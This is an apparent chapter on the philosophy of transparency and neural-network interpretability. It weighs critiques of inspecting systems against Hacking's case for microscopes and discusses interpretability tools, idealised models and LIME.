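- Exposure may change nothing if the people it exposes cannot be shamed.
- Openness can harm vulnerable people.
- An organisation can bury the one important document under reams of paper.
- Debate can shrink to a false choice between total secrecy and total openness.
- Individuals carry the burden of finding and interpreting the information.
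- Openness does not reliably create trust.
- Professions limit what outsiders can see in order to protect their expertise.

The remaining three concern knowledge. One is that people can see inside a system without understanding it. Ananny and Crawford take their examples from education. Friedrich Froebel, who founded the kindergarten, gave children objects that showed how complex patterns come from simple parts. Seymour Papert's programming language LOGO let children build working models of their own. Later designers of children's construction kits hid some mechanisms and let children manipulate others. On this account, people learn how a complex system works by acting on it and watching how it responds, and showing them everything at once may not help. This is a good argument against merely looking, but it has less force against research on neural networks, where people can also intervene.

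Transparency also has technical limits. Engineers with complete access to a system may still be unable to say why it fails. Google's photo app tagged Black people as "gorillas". The presumed cause was too few Black faces in the training data, but the app had earlier mistaken people of all races for dogs, and the engineers could not say precisely where the problem lay. A program might also infer a person's race, use the result and discard it, so that a freedom-of-information request would find no record of it. With a neural network this need not be an obstacle, since people can rerun it to recover the activations. The photo app is a harder case for defenders of inspection, because its engineers could look at everything and still could not explain the error.

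The last limit is that systems change over time. Even if a company published an algorithm's code, training data and test data, people would have only a snapshot. A platform that keeps learning from its users, or whose owner keeps changing its settings, may change before anyone finishes studying it. Ananny and Crawford conclude that there is no single system to see inside, but that depends on what counts as the system. The Kimi K3 file will hold the same parameters in ten years, but a company that builds a chatbot on it could change the chatbot's instructions, filters and search tools every month. A correct account of the file might then be a poor guide to the chatbot.

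Ananny and Crawford therefore propose that people look across systems instead of inside them. They treat an algorithmic system as an assemblage of code, data, people, institutions and habits, whose significance lies in the connections among them. For example, Rudin reports typing errors in COMPAS forms. Studying the scoring formula, however simple it was, would not reveal these errors, but following a form from the clerk to the judge might.

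Looking inside a system is still useful when one also looks across it. To know which typing errors change a score, one has to know what the formula does with each entry. Ananny and Crawford partly agree, since they write that access to code may be necessary for accountability but is insufficient. Elsewhere they go further and deny that people can understand such systems by looking inside to see what they "really" are. Their examples support the claim that access is insufficient, but the denial rests on a view of truth that they take from pragmatism and actor-network theory. On this view, people and things achieve truth through their relations, so nobody could simply uncover it.

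### Tools that people stop noticing

Even a careful, competent operator may mistake the panel for the plant. Ihde's *A phenomenology of instrumentation* (1979) starts from Martin Heidegger's observation that a tool "withdraws" in use. A carpenter attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer until its head comes loose. Ihde later developed postphenomenology, which *Phenomenology and the Philosophy of Technology* describes as phenomenology (the study of experience) transformed by pragmatism. Postphenomenology starts from an organism in its environment rather than from a subject facing an object.

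These philosophers call a tool transparent when its user sees *through* it, which Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish from seeing into a device. If Heidegger and Ihde are right, people are least likely to examine a tool's influence when the tool works smoothly, which is also when they rely on it most. A researcher who uses the same visualisation program every day may come to see features where a beginner sees coloured bars.

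*In Between Us* (Van Den Eede, 2011) finds an essential contradiction between transparency of use and transparency of a technology's social origins and effects. For example, when an app lets people order a taxi with one touch, it is so easy to use that passengers rarely wonder who sets the fares or how the company assigns drivers. To ask these questions, they have to shift their attention from getting a taxi to the app itself.

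Peter-Paul Verbeek replied in *Expanding mediation theory* that the two dimensions complement each other, and that users and designers need a "double vision" that takes in both. This advice presupposes that people can notice a tool's influence if they try. Verbeek also made the much larger claim that mediation is the origin of both the person and the thing, whereas Van Den Eede's talk of an "in-between" suggests that the two exist first and that mediation then happens between them.

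### Interpretations that arise between model, tool and reader

In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mistufuji (2026) make a claim of this larger kind about explainable AI. They draw on Karen Barad, a philosopher trained in physics, to make the strongest version of the argument from mediation. They reject three assumptions they find in much of the field: that what needs explaining exists within the model, that researchers can discover at least some of it, and that the tools and people doing the explaining barely affect it.

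Barad's theory grew out of the double-slit experiment. Particles that pass one at a time through two narrow slits build up a pattern of light and dark bands on a screen, but the bands disappear if the experimenter measures which slit each particle goes through. The physicist Niels Bohr concluded that what people observe depends on the measuring apparatus. Barad turned this into a general theory, in which observer, instrument and object take shape together in the act of measuring rather than existing separately beforehand. Barad calls the provisional boundary that a measurement draws between them an "agential cut".

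Morreale and colleagues describe three ways of thinking about an explanation and write a formula for each. M stands for the model, A for the tool, H for the human interpreter, C for the context and E for the explanation.

| The tool works like | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A lens | M′ = φ(M), with φ close to the identity; E = ψ(M′) | The interpreter reads the model almost as it is |
| A mirror | M̃ = φ(M, A), with φ not the identity; E = ψ(M̃) | The interpreter reads a distorted image of the model |
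| Slits that produce a diffraction pattern | δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ); Δ = Σδᵢ; E = Ψ(Δ) | The interpreter reads a pattern built up from several combinations of model, tool, person and context |

Researchers who use a saliency map to find where a model "looked" treat the map as a lens. Others treat the tool as a mirror, admitting that their results are approximations but still assuming that there is an original to approximate. Morreale and colleagues prefer the metaphor of diffraction, in which the model contains no finished explanation to be found. For instance, they write that there is no stable edge-detecting neuron, only an activation that appears related to edges given prior knowledge and technical conventions. Working through several explanations also changes the interpreter (H′ ≠ H).

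They illustrate this with an imaginary developer who wants to know what a music generator associates with the word "sacred". The developer asks for a string quartet for a sacred ceremony, changes the word to "religious", then removes one region's tracks from the training data. Several users annotate the results. Comparing them might show that the generator links the word to organs and choirs only when the training data includes tracks from that region.

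The network of nine numbers supports part of this view. Its numbers leave open whether the unit h2 detects "at least two on" or "all on", so the choice of label depends on the network's relation to something else, such as its purpose. But the network rules out most labels. For example, h2 does not detect "x1 is on", because it stays off when only x1 is on, and changing the tool, reader or context would not make that label fit.

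The formula for diffraction supports the same conclusion, because the model, M, is one of its inputs. Suppose people change only the model, keeping the tool, reader and context the same. If the pattern changes, they have learned something about how the two models differ. If the pattern would be the same for every model, the explanation is an artifact, an apparent finding produced by the method rather than the thing studied. The imaginary developer would then have learned nothing about the music generator. Experiments can show which is true of a given method.

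The parallel with physics is also loose. Measuring which slit a particle goes through destroys the pattern on the screen, whereas recording the activation of h2 changes neither the activation nor the output. Barad intends the theory to apply well beyond physics, so this difference does not refute it, but the experiment that makes the theory persuasive for particles has no counterpart here.

Morreale and colleagues also cite Fazi, who argues that human and machine abstractions have no common measure, so people who open the black box may find nothing to translate. This argument does not depend on mediation, since it would apply even if every instrument were perfect. It is closer to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's worry about alien concepts, or to W. V. Quine's doubt that translation has one right answer. Fazi's argument may be true of only some of what a network computes, and researchers are unlikely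 to find out which parts without trying to interpret the network.

### The argument in steps

An argument from mediation to the conclusion that nobody can know how a system works by looking into it would need steps like these:

1. People can look into a system only through a medium, such as an image, a measure, a tool or a description.
2. Every medium shapes what people see through it.
3. So nobody sees a system as it is in itself.
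4. To know how a system works, people have to see it as it is in itself.
5. So nobody can know how a system works by looking into it.

The first two steps are hard to deny if language and eyesight count as media. But the phrase "as it is in itself" is ambiguous. If it describes how people see the system, it means seeing with nothing in between. Step 3 then follows, but nobody has given a reason to believe step 4. If the phrase describes what people see, it means properties that the system has whether or not anyone looks. Step 4 is then reasonable, but step 3 no longer follows, because people can see such properties through a medium.

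In 1985 the Australian philosopher David Stove gave this kind of inference first prize in his own competition to find the worst argument in the world. According to Franklin (2002), in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, half the marks were for how bad an argument was and half for how widely philosophers endorsed it. The winning argument was that we can know things only as they are related to us, or only under our own concepts, so we cannot know them as they are in themselves. Alan Olding caricatured it as "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see." Stove's own parody was that we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves, because we can eat them only under the physiological and chemical conditions of eating.

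Franklin uses an electronic calculator to explain the mistake. When someone types 2 + 2, the display shows 4 because of the wiring, but also because 2 + 2 is 4, since engineers set up the wiring to agree with arithmetic. In the same way, a complete history of how software, measurements and professional training led a researcher to a belief about a network does not show that the belief is false. If the methods are good, the researcher holds the belief partly because it is true.

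A critic could replace step 4 with the premise that media distort what they show and nobody can find out how. Media do distort, but often in ways that people know well. For example, mirrors reverse lettering, so many ambulances have the word "ambulance" written backwards on the front for drivers to read in their mirrors.

People can also discover a distortion they did not know about. Suppose someone inspects the network of nine numbers in a program that rounds everything to whole numbers, with halves going to the nearest even number. The constants in h1, h2 and the output unit are really −0.5, −1.5 and −0.5, but the program displays 0, −2 and 0. With both inputs on, the person works out that h1 is on, that h2 receives 2 − 2 = 0 and so stays off, and that the output must be on. When the network runs, the output is off. The person now knows that either the display or their reasoning is wrong,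 without having had an unmediated view of the network.

The critic may answer that the person read the output on a screen, which is another medium. But the mistake would stay hidden only if the screen were wrong in a way that exactly matched the rounding. How likely that is depends on the devices, as Ian Hacking argued about microscopes. The test would miss some distortions. If the constant in h2 had been −1.2 and the program had shown only that number wrongly, as −1, the person would still have predicted all four outputs correctly. The new premise is therefore true of some media in some circumstances and false of others, so it does not establish step 5.

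Franklin accepts that there is a real problem about how people get from their own experience to the world. The worst argument was so bad because it claimed immediately that there was no way to do so. Some philosophers, including Stove, deny that people were ever confined to their own experience. Descartes relied on God's help. A more moderate answer is that the external world is the best explanation of our experience, much as atoms are the best explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Franklin complains that nobody understands well what makes one explanation better than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument from predictive success faces the same difficulty.

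Franklin also separates Stove's target from an older sceptical argument, that no mark distinguishes the true from the false. Critics of transparency would do better to rely on this older argument. If a right and a wrong diagram of a network look equally convincing, and researchers have no test to tell them apart, they do not know which one they have, even if it is the right one. A critic who argues this way needs evidence about particular tools, and the argument fails if somebody finds a better test.

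### Whether the critics' own accounts are exempt

The critics themselves make many confident claims about systems. Flyverbom describes what Google left out of its reports, and Ananny and Crawford describe what the photo app's engineers could not explain. They learned these things from company blogs, press reports and other people's research, which would be impossible if mediation ruled out knowledge. Looking across a system is also mediated, because whoever follows a form from the clerk to the judge depends on records, interviews and people's memories.

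The difficulty is most serious for Morreale and colleagues. They point out that, in a group of language-model features that researchers had labelled "Michael Jordan", some respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. This is a good criticism, but it counts against the label only if the features really do respond that way, whoever is looking. Morreale and colleagues also write that explanations gain credibility where different methods repeatedly converge. Convergence would matter most obviously because the methods are detecting the same thing in the model, although they might also agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

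They could reply that their own account is also a situated interpretation, and that they recommend it as useful or responsible, not as the truth about explainable AI. That reply would be consistent, but it would give no reason to stop searching for mechanisms to researchers who find that more useful. It would also fit badly with their statement that their reading *reveals* the assumptions behind existing methods, because the people they criticise talk about models in the same way.

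In *Conceptual Idealism and Stove's Gem*, Musgrave (1999) describes meeting an extreme form of this view in Amsterdam, where the sociologist Gerard de Vries told him that different theories have different worlds. De Vries said that new entities came into being when somebody invented the concept of a person with an IQ two standard deviations above the mean. Musgrave replied that there must then be two ways of making babies. The people in the new category already existed. Likewise, Google's photo app was mislabelling people before any engineer tried to explain why. Someone who follows Barad can say that the explanation came into being only when people, tools and model came together, but would need a further argument to say the same of the fault.

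### The reply that the target is a naive ideal

Most of the critics could answer that they never said knowledge is impossible. They are attacking the naive belief that disclosure by itself lets people see things as they are. Flyverbom says outright that the point is not to criticise transparency as such or to call for less of it, and that more disclosure can help against corruption. Ihde's and Van Den Eede's observations about unnoticed tools do not require a stronger claim, and neither does Alloa's "mediated immediacy". *This Obscure Thing Called Transparency* (Alloa 2022), a collection of essays, includes a chapter by Philippe Van Parijs in defence of transparency.

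Koivisto writes that people do not see things as they really are, but also that they need objective knowledge of the world. These claims are consistent only if "as they really are" means "with nothing in between". Ananny and Crawford allow that seeing a system's inner workings can provide insight, but their theory of truth goes beyond an attack on the naive ideal. Verbeek's claim about the origin of entities also goes beyond it, as does Morreale and colleagues' entire argument, since they deny that the model contains an explanation to be known.

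If critics of inspection reject only the naive ideal, they and its defenders are not far apart. They still differ over how much it matters that everything is mediated, because that fact does not help anyone choose between media. A developer's published summary of how its model works and the model's parameter file are both media, but outsiders who have the file can run it and test the summary against it. A company that wanted to keep its file secret could even use the critics' argument to claim that a well-written summary should be enough, since nobody sees a model directly anyway.

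Few people would defend the naive ideal. Flyverbom finds something like it in corporate publicity, as when Google presented a page of privacy settings as an effort to give users "greater transparency and control". People can also act on the ideal without believing it. The operator at the control panel knows that the lamp and the valve are separate things, but may still report that the valve is closed when the lamp goes out.

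## The view that instruments can give knowledge of what they show

An operator who knows that the lamp and the valve are separate still has to decide when to rely on the lamp. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of the 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking argues that scientists can judge well when to rely on an instrument, even if they have misunderstood how it works. He accepts that a microscope shapes what people see, but he thinks they can learn to tell which parts of the image come from the specimen and which are artifacts.

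### How a microscope makes an image

In 1873 Ernst Abbe, who worked for the lens maker Carl Zeiss, explained how a microscope forms an image. For two centuries people had wrongly thought of it as a stronger magnifying glass. Abbe studied the fine parallel lines on a diatom, a microscopic alga. When light passes through closely spaced lines, some of it goes straight on and some bends away at angles that depend on the spacing. This is called diffraction. To show the lines, the microscope has to collect the straight light and at least the first of the bent beams, which then interfere to form the image.

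If green light with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres shines straight up through lines d micrometres apart, the first bent beam leaves at an angle θ for which sin θ = 0.55/d. This angle is about 33° for lines 1 micrometre apart and about 66° for lines 0.6 micrometres apart. A lens that collects light up to 45° from the vertical will show the more widely spaced lines, but the closer ones will look like an even grey. Oil between the specimen and the lens shortens the wavelength by about a third, which reduces the second angle to about 38°, so the closer lines appear too. Microscopists could therefore use Abbe's theory to predict which details their lenses would miss and to recover some of them.

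A president of the Royal Microscopical Society concluded from Abbe's work that nobody sees *through* a microscope, because a microscope does not work like ordinary vision. There were also older reasons to distrust microscopes. Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow one in his laboratory in 1800. The lenses of the time focused red and blue light from the same point in different places, so a sharp red image lay on top of a blue smear. As late as the 1860s, biologists were arguing about whether the globules they saw, which were artifacts, belonged to living material. Hacking thinks Bichat's ban was sensible in 1800 but would have been foolish in 1983, because by then microscopists had many ways to catch artifacts.

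Most of these ways do not depend on a theory of the instrument. Hacking gives an example he heard from Heinz Post, about pictures of large molecules from a field emission microscope. Scientists first thought that the pictures showed something like shadows, and later learned that they came from diffraction, but went on trusting them as before. They may have been merely stubborn, and whether their continued trust was justified depends on what other grounds they had.

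### Interfering, comparing and building

People learn to see with a microscope by doing things under it. A beginner cannot tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland until they have started dissecting a fly at low magnification. Hacking's main example is microinjection. A biologist gently turns a screw on a large plunger and, through the microscope, sees a glass needle they made jerk through the wall of a cell and fluid ooze from its tip. If the biologist is clumsy, the cell bursts. The biologist's movements repeatedly match what they see in detail, which makes it hard to believe that the cell wall exists only in the image.

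Agreement between different instruments is another reason to trust what they show. Electron microscopes show small dots in blood platelets, called dense bodies. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer expected to prove that these were artifacts. He mounted slices of platelets on a metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find each slice again, and photographed them with an electron microscope. Then he stained the slices whose dots formed the most striking arrangements and photographed them with a fluorescence microscope, which records light that the specimen itself gives off. The dots were in the same places in both sets of photographs, which convinced Skaer that they were not artifacts.

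Hacking says it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both instruments produced the same false pattern, because they rely on almost entirely unrelated physics. Suppose we divide a square of the grid into 100 places and each microscope shows dots in five of them. If the dots were randomly placed artifacts, the chance of both microscopes showing them in the same five places would be about one in 75 million. One can follow this argument without knowing what dense bodies are, since it shows only that something in the platelet has that arrangement.

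The grid is Hacking's third piece of evidence. Manufacturers draw a large grid in pen and ink, letter the squares, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result to make a tiny disc. Almost any kind of microscope shows the same letters on the disc. Since people made the disc to have that structure, and a dozen unrelated physical processes show it, Hacking thinks only someone who believed in a deceiving demon could doubt that the structure is there.

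Hacking does not call these grounds conclusive. If black patches on a hot road stay in the same place when people look from several positions, they are probably puddles, but people are sometimes wrong about puddles, and about microscope images too. A good image has to preserve the spatial relations among the object's parts, once users have discounted the artifacts, but it doesn't have to look like the object. Crystallographers often prefer to study a crystal in a pattern that is roughly the crystal turned inside out, with near parts far away and far parts near. They can do this because they know how the pattern relates to the crystal.

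### Windows, engines and rainbows

Hacking was arguing against constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only to be right about what people can observe. On this view, a scientist can accept a theory and work with it without believing its claims about anything else. Van Fraassen, the view's leading advocate, defends it in *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001). By observation he means perception without instruments. The moons of Jupiter count as observable because an astronaut could go and look at them, but a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, does not because nobody can shrink to its size.

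People usually think of a microscope as a window onto a world too small to see, but van Fraassen suggests thinking of it as an engine that creates new things to see. Iron filings scattered on paper above an electromagnet form curved lines when the current is turned on. One can describe this as a window onto an invisible magnetic field. But whatever one believes about fields, the experimenter has produced a new visible pattern that any theory of magnetism now has to fit.

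A microscope produces images, and van Fraassen compares these with rainbows. A rainbow looks like a coloured arch, but there is no arch. Two people standing apart see it in different places against the clouds. Yet they are not imagining it, since a camera records it too, and it always appears at an angle of 42° that depends on the positions of the sun, the cloud and the observer. He calls it a "public hallucination". Kusch (2015), in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work*, sets out how the microscope image fits among other images:

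| Image | Can several people see it or photograph it? | Is it a picture of a real thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Dream or after-image | No | No |
| Rainbow or mirage | Yes | No |
| Reflection or shadow | Yes | Yes |
| Microscope image | Yes | Van Fraassen leaves this open |

Feser (2026), in *Van Fraassen on microscopy*, objects that if a microscope image is like a reflection, it must reflect something, which is all a realist wants. But Kusch explains that van Fraassen put microscope images in brackets when he grouped them with reflections, to show that he was taking no position on whether they are copies. This reply works less well against Feser's other objection. Someone who looks at books through glasses sees the books, not an image in the glasses, and looking through a microscope seems more like this than like looking at a reflection.

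Van Fraassen has a reason for treating microscopes differently from reflections. A person who sees a tree reflected in water can also look at the tree directly, and so can find out how the tree, the reflection and their own position are related. Someone who looks at a paramecium through a microscope has no other way to see it, so they can only *postulate* that the image is related to the paramecium as a reflection is to a tree.

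Van Fraassen concludes that nobody is obliged to believe in paramecia, not that believing in them is irrational. He says something similar about the physicist Siméon Poisson, who was convinced that light consisted of particles. Poisson designed an experiment to refute the wave theory, but it became famous as evidence for that theory. Van Fraassen says that Poisson was not irrational to believe in particles of light, but would not have been irrational to suspend judgement either. He adds that he does not much mind if readers reject his view of the ordinary light microscope, so long as they accept it for the electron microscope.

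### Calibration, shared input and circularity

In 1985 van Fraassen had already replied to two of Hacking's arguments, though Kusch notes that he did not reply to the one about interference. He answered the argument about dense bodies by suggesting that people may have adjusted one type of microscope until it agreed with the other, which would explain the agreement. He also pointed out that both instruments receive the same specimen, and that similar mechanisms acting on the same input will give similar images whether or not the images are accurate. He objected that the argument about the grid is circular. People trust the microscope's image of the grid because they trust the process that shrank it, but their evidence for trusting that process comes partly from what they see through microscopes.

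Kusch thinks these replies succeed, but the calibration reply does not fully explain the agreement. Makers could adjust a fluorescence microscope until it agreed with an electron microscope on familiar samples. But if both then show five dots in the same places in a new sample, where nobody knew what would appear, the earlier adjustment explains the match only if both microscopes are responding to something in the sample. Moreover, Skaer expected the microscopes to disagree.

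Anyone who gives the reply about shared input accepts that both instruments respond to something. The images could still misrepresent it, but both would have to distort its arrangement in the same way. It is harder to say what kind of argument Hacking is using. He denies that he is inferring the truth of a theory from how well it explains things. In *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, Reiner and Pierson (1995) argue that his case for unobservable entities depends on such an inference, and so is no stronger than other arguments for realism.

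*Ground Truth and Virtual Reality* (Seager 1995) calls van Fraassen's reply "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying" and tries to strengthen it. Van Fraassen had already allowed that scientists can immerse themselves in a theory, talking and reasoning in its terms, without believing everything it implies. Seager argues that this immersion is more like entering a virtual reality than learning a language, so it covers handling instruments as well as talking. A trainee in a flight simulator can become very good at pulling a lever to make the ground drop away without believing that there is any ground. Perhaps a biologist who turns the screw and sees the needle enter the cell could take the same attitude.

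This gives the constructive empiricist a reply about interference. But a simulator responds consistently because programmers built it to, and something must also make the image of the cell respond consistently to the screw. The image has to agree with chemistry too, since Hacking notes that biochemists find distinct chemical properties in the structures that microscopes show. A constructive empiricist can decline to say what produces this consistency, but that gives nobody else a reason to doubt that it is a cell.

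### A series of shrinking grids

The charge of circularity has a more direct answer. Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, examines an argument that Philip Kitcher took from Galileo. Galileo's critics suspected that the lights his telescope showed near Jupiter were artifacts. He pointed the telescope at distant buildings, which anyone could walk up to and check, and then argued that the sky was not so different from the earth that the telescope should fail there. In Magnus's version, the argument has three premises:

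1. The instrument gives correct answers up to and along the vague boundary of what people can check without it.
2. The reasons people have given for expecting it to fail beyond that boundary are mistaken.
3. There is some positive reason to expect it to go on working there.

Kitcher had only the first two. Magnus adds the third because a constructive empiricist can fairly ask for it. For the microscope, he imagines a series of grids, from one that anybody can read with the naked eye to one that nobody can. People can check both the microscope and the shrinking process on the larger grids. Nothing suggests that either behaves differently just below the size that the sharpest eyes can make out, and there is a positive reason to expect that the microscope won't, since it is the same piece of glass. Once people trust the light microscope, they can use it to check the electron microscope on objects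 large enough for both.

Gava (2014), in *Do Constructive Empiricists See Paramecia Too?*, adds that van Fraassen's contrast with the tree is circular because it assumes that people can investigate the relation between an image and its object only with the naked eye, which is what the two sides disagree about. Gava thinks a constructive empiricist can accept that people see paramecia and count them as observable.

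Magnus does not think the same strategy can show that successful theories are true. A microscope is made of the same glass whether it is pointed at a penny or a paramecium, but successful theories have no common material, so people need some other reason to think that what holds for one holds for the next. This matters for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that an explanation which predicts a network's activations is probably close to the truth. Their argument infers an explanation's truth from its success, which is different from showing that a tool works on networks people can check.

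### The microscope in interpretability research

Researchers who study neural networks often compare their tools to microscopes. *Zoom In* (2020), an introduction to research on circuits (the parts of a network that carry out particular computations), begins with moments when science "zoomed in", such as when microscopes let people see cells, which led to cell biology. OpenAI named its public collection of visualisations Microscope. The collection started with nine image models, which OpenAI compared to the few "model organisms" that biologists concentrate on. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic also described its tools for tracing computations in language models as a microscope.

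Interference works better in networks than in cells. A biologist who injects a cell may damage it without anyone noticing, but researchers can change a single activation in a network and then undo the change. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that, with such exact access, researchers cannot blame a failed experiment on something they were unable to measure or control. If a tool suggests how a network works and the matching experiment fails, the tool's explanation is possible but inaccurate.

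Researchers also need such experiments to apply Harding's test of whether a model uses the information in its activations. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) relies on such experiments to study models that carry out intermediate reasoning steps in their activations instead of writing them out.

A researcher can intervene exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the network of nine numbers, the unit h2 is always either 0 or 1, and its only effect is to turn the output off. Suppose a researcher sets h2 to −1 while both inputs are off. The output unit then receives 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and switches on. The result is repeatable, but a researcher who concluded that h2 is there to turn the output on would be wrong, because h2 never takes the value −1 by itself. The biologist's burst cell is a similar case, but it is easy to notice.

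The grid argument also applies to networks, and in one respect it is stronger there. People can write a network's parameters by hand so that it follows an algorithm they have chosen, then see whether a tool finds that algorithm. Van Fraassen's charge of circularity has little force here, because people can check what the network contains without the tool, by reading the parameters in the file and, if the network is small, working through every case on paper.

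The difficulty is with Magnus's third premise. His grids differ only in size, but a trained network may be organised differently from a hand-built one. A builder might give each unit one job, while training might spread one job over thousands of units. A tool that works on the first could fail on the second, much as a lens that resolves wide lines blurs narrow ones into grey. Researchers can narrow the gap by testing tools on intermediate cases, such as small trained networks they have fully worked out by other means. But intermediate cases can't remove another difference. The builder of a network intended h2 to detect "all on" or "at least two on", so a tool's label for it can be right or wrong. Nobody intended anything by a unit in a trained network, and people disagree about whether it has one correct label.

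Agreement between instruments is the weakest of the three grounds. Electron microscopes and fluorescence microscopes use different physics, whereas interpretability tools mostly do arithmetic on the same activations. These tools also tend to share assumptions. According to Williams and colleagues, a core working assumption of the field is that features are the fundamental components of deep networks, though not everyone in the field shares it. They warn that researchers need to distinguish real obstacles from artifacts of their own explanatory schemes. If a network does not work through features, several tools designed to detect features might all report them anyway.

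Suppose each of two tools gives a false result in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases, but if the errors come from a shared false assumption, both will be wrong in 10%, and the second tool adds nothing. Van Fraassen's replies to Hacking also have more force here than they had against the dense bodies. Researchers who adjust a new tool until it finds the features that an older tool found cannot count the agreement as evidence. Two tools might also both find that a model's activations record which language a text is in, when that information came from the text and the model doesn't use it.

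Researchers can get more independent evidence by comparing methods that use different kinds of information. They might predict from a model's parameters alone that a certain unit responds to a certain kind of text, find the same unit separately by recording activations, and then predict which answers will change when the unit is switched off. These methods could still share assumptions, but not as many as three analyses of the same activations would.

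### When people can read every activation

Van Fraassen's doubt concerns things that nobody can observe, and it is not clear that a network's activations are among them. Nobody can see an activation in a chip with the naked eye, but a person could calculate it on paper from the parameters and the input. For Kimi K3, which uses about 50 billion parameters for each token, this would take roughly 1,600 years per token at one multiplication a second. Nobody could do this in practice, but van Fraassen counts Jupiter's moons as observable even though nobody could travel to them when Galileo looked at them.

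Researchers can also check how activations relate to inputs. A researcher who thinks that a group of units becomes active when a text mentions Paris can compare the activations with the text over thousands of texts, much as someone can look from a reflection to the tree. But the researcher may have to postulate that the activations *represent* Paris to the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that it is not clear that anyone has a test for whether a feature is real. They also allow that even if activations pass Harding's tests for representation, it might not be entirely clear that they are about something in the world.

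Hacking knew of a similar problem with microscopes. In March 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said that the label made no sense, given how little anyone then understood about genes. Even if nothing was wrong with the picture, people needed a better idea of what a gene is and does before they could say whether they were looking at one, and a sharper picture would not have given them that.

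Some researchers' attitude towards features is close to van Fraassen's. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies this attitude to the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many candidate features, with only a few active at a time. A constructive empiricist would use these features to predict and control the model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. This avoids a hard question about what concepts are, but it still requires beliefs that go beyond the evidence. On van Fraassen's definition, accepting a theory means believing all its claims about what people can observe, including in cases that nobody has tried. Someone who relies on a feature to predict a model's answers to new questions can be wrong about those answers whether or not they believe that the feature is real.

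Everyone who runs the same tool with the same settings might find the same feature even if the tool helped produce it, just as everyone who stands in the same spot sees a rainbow in the same place. People discovered that there is no arch by walking about and noticing that the rainbow moved. A researcher can run a similar test by changing the tool's settings, its random starting point or the texts it learned from, while leaving the network alone. If the feature changes each time, the tool is at least partly responsible for it. If the feature stays the same, the researcher has ruled out those causes, but not an assumption built into every version of the tool.

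## The view that understanding comes from simplified models

Hacking wants microscope users to discount whatever the instrument adds to the image. Some philosophers of science, however, think that certain distortions are worth keeping, because people can understand complicated things only through simplified representations. On this view, an explanation of a neural network is not defective just because it differs from the network, since an explanation that left nothing out would not help anyone understand it.

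In a 1946 story, Jorge Luis Borges imagined an empire whose cartographers made a map the size of the empire, matching it point for point. Later generations saw that the map was useless and abandoned it. It would have been no easier to find one's way on the map than in the empire itself. A complete record of a network's computation has the same fault. Ayonrinde and Jaburi found such a record too long and unstructured to be enlightening.

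Useful maps often distort things as well as leaving them out. The map of the London Underground shows neat lines where the real tunnels rarely run straight. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, calls this kind of intentional distortion an idealisation. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that a subway map can change the distances between stations but must have the right lines, stations and intersections. Passengers can rely on it to decide where to change trains, but not whether it would be quicker to walk.

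### Whether understanding must rest on truths

Many philosophers have held that an explanation has to be true. Otherwise, chemists who believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston would have explained fire. It is less clear that understanding also has to rest on truths. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who does not understand why their house burned down because they blame vandals, when the cause was faulty wiring. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to conclude that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

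The philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik argue that science depends on useful falsehoods. A standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure (P) and volume (V) to its amount (n) and temperature (T), where R is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". She calls a model "true enough" if it is approximately true, or if it is wrong only in respects or cases that do not matter for its purpose.

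The van der Waals equation is more accurate than the ideal gas law because it allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 25 °C in a 25-litre container, the two equations agree to within half a per cent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39. The ideal gas law is easier to use where it works. People can also learn from it that attraction hardly matters in a thin gas, because the law ignores attraction and still gets the pressure nearly right.

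Some idealisations distort things that do matter. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes Potochnik's example of vampire bats, which feed other bats that have failed to find blood. Biologists use a model of an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain how this habit could evolve. Sexual reproduction and limited numbers affect how real bats evolve, but including them would make it harder to see the pattern that interests the biologists, which is that sharing benefits bats in the long run because those that share get help when they need it.

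Someone who thinks understanding must rest on truths can reply that what people learn from simplified models is true. For example, attraction between molecules makes little difference to the pressure of a thin gas, even if people learn this from the ideal gas law, which falsely assumes there is no attraction. Both sides can agree that people who use the law need to know when attraction starts to matter. For neural networks, too, knowing when to rely on a simplified explanation matters more than settling this dispute.

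### A straight line in place of a curve

LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a surrogate that imitates a black box near a single input. Suppose a bank's model has refused someone a loan. LIME makes many copies of the application with details such as salary and debt changed, and runs the bank's model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, counting the copies most like the real application most heavily. If the linear model has a large weight on debt, the applicant learns that debt was important to the refusal. For a photograph, LIME greys out parts of the image instead.

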